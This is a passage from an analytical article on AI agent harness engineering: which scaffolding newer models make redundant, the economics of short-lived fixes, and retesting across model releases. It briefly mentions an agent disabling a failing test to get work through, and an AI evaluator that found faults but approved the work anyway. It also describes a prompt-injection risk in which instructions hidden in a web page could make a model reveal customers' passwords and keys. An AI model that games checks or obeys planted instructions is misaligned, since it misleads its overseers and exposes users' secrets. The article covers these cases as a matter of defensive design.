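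- Long business processes with many agents need reliable records and handovers, and no single model should have to keep track of everything.

He accepts that format rules, long explanations of tools and rigid retry loops will disappear. His team removed Kimi CLI's special code for scheduling helper agents and running tools in parallel, and let the model write scripts to do both. However, the article also describes this removal as only a plan. The team then turned to communication between agents.

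The first reason actually supports absorption, since a customer can discard a harness once the model has learned from it. The second is a reason to expect new engineering, but not to expect any existing fix to last. The third is the strongest, because a shared record is useful however capable each agent is. But that doesn't mean several agents are better than one, and in the experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues they weren't. stdrc also has a stake in the question, because his company, Raft, builds software for coordinating agents.

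### What the engineering supplies

These forecasts conflict less once we separate the parts of a harness by what they supply:

| What it supplies | Example | What a more capable model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | Sprints, reminders to double-check | Often makes it redundant |
| Information | A company's prices, quirks of its code | Can find and use it with less help, if it has access |
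| Access and permissions | A computer, passwords, approval to delete files | Makes better use of access but cannot grant itself permission |
| Outside checks | Automated tests, a separate evaluator | Makes fewer errors, so some checks stop being worth their cost |
| Lower cost | Reusing text the model has already processed | Little, unless the new model is also cheaper |
| Human review | An engineer approves changes to critical code | Lets people review less, if they have reason to trust it |

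Developers can train reasoning steps into a model because the same habits help on tasks they can generate in bulk. But private information, like the map projection in the earthquake task, has to come from outside the model. OpenAI tells developers to leave the current date out of prompts for GPT-5.5 because the model already has it. A model can't have learned today's date in training, so presumably OpenAI's software now supplies it.

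Models often need both ability and the right information. Anthropic tested whether its automated code review would have caught a bug that made Claude Code forgetful. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then gave its reviewer access to more code. Some knowledge is harder to provide because nobody has written it down. Haidar (2026) argues in *The Scaffolding Under the Speed* that AI-generated workflows can miss such knowledge and that the people who use a process need the authority to change it.

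Access can help a strong model a lot. Anthropic reports that letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter its search results raised its BrowseComp score from 45.3% to 61.6%. This removed about 30% of its failures. However capable a model is, whoever owns the account or the data still decides what it is permitted to do, such as whether it may delete a database.

Security barriers can matter more as models become more capable. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted service, the code Claude wrote ran in the same place where customers' passwords and access keys were kept. An attacker who hid instructions in a web page might have gotten the model to reveal those passwords and keys. Engineers often respond to this risk by limiting what each key can do, but a smarter model may find more uses for a limited key than they expect. Anthropic instead keeps the keys where the code can't reach them, and separate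 software uses them on the model's behalf.

Outside checks matter because a model may repeat its own mistake when reviewing its work. If it misreads a request and bases its tests on the same misreading, the program will pass those tests. A better model misreads fewer requests, but its own tests still won't reveal the ones it does misread. A second copy of the model is only partly independent as a reviewer. Early versions of Anthropic's evaluator found real faults but approved the work anyway, and it took several rounds of prompt changes to make the evaluator stricter.

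The company's advice on such checks differs even between models of one generation. It tells users of Opus 5 not to have helper agents verify the model's work, but says separate verifiers tend to do better than self-criticism for Fable 5.

Two fixes for the same mistake may not stay useful for equally long. *Agent Harness Engineering* (April 2026) opposes simply waiting for the next model and recommends turning every mistake into a permanent rule. If an agent disables a failing test, the engineer adds a written instruction against this and a small program that checks each change for disabled tests. A later model may not need the instruction, but it makes sense to keep the program because it takes almost no compute and works whether or not the model follows instructions.

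Developers can also reduce human review, but doing so took a lot of engineering at Anthropic. Wu said people once reviewed every change to Claude Code. Over more than six months, the team stopped human review of certain files once the automated reviewer was catching every problem in them. When a change later caused an incident, the team added it to the reviewer's tests. Named engineers still approve changes to the most critical code.

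### When a short-lived fix still pays

An engineer who expects a fix to become redundant may still be right to build it. Suppose the fix takes two months and $40,000 to build, then saves $15,000 a month and costs $1,000 a month to maintain. Removing it later costs $2,000. If it becomes redundant six months after work begins, the company gets four months of use:

4 × ($15,000 − $1,000) − $40,000 − $2,000 = $14,000

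| Months from start until the fix is redundant | Months of use | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −$14,000 |
| 5 | 3 | $0 |
| 6 | 4 | $14,000 |
| 12 | 10 | $98,000 |

A fix is worth keeping until it no longer adds enough to justify maintaining it, which may be long after a newer model has overtaken it. That point is hard to predict. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, but some parts of its harness lasted through several releases and others only one.

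Removing a fix also costs money. If removal cost $20,000 in the example, the six-month fix would lose $4,000. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that the next generation of models will absorb almost all harness code, and that teams who treat their harness as permanent will spend a year removing it. It therefore makes sense to build short-lived fixes as separate parts that are easy to delete. Faster programming also makes more short-lived fixes worthwhile. Wu told Willison that getting from an idea to a working feature used to take six to twelve months and now takes perhaps a week.

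### Retesting at each release

Anthropic reruns its full test suite on each new model, and since the April mistake it has promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model separately. It also removes lines one at a time to measure their effect. This can mislead when two parts cover the same weakness, because each looks unnecessary while the other is present, so it also helps to test the harness with all the apparently unnecessary parts removed together.

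Small teams will struggle to detect small losses. A team needs about 2,900 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, by the usual standard of statistical significance. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but few companies have thousands of realistic tasks with reliable scoring. They can more easily check whether removing a part causes a large loss, and whether removing it saves enough time or money to justify a small loss.

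General advice is a poor substitute for such tests. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that removing examples from its instructions was "extremely helpful" because the model was more creative than the examples. But Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format and tone of an answer. Both can be right. An example of a report format shows the model what the customer wants, while an example of how to use a tool may only limit what the model tries. The guide advises developers to test any technique measured on one model before applying it to another.

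Futurum Group's *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* objects that customers bear much of the burden of this retesting. Sometimes developers have to remove a fix. They used to write the first words of Claude's answer themselves to force a certain format, but models from Claude 4.6 onward reject requests that do this. Anthropic says newer models mostly don't need this fix, but it also offers a replacement that forces answers into a specified format, so part of the fix has moved into Anthropic's own software.
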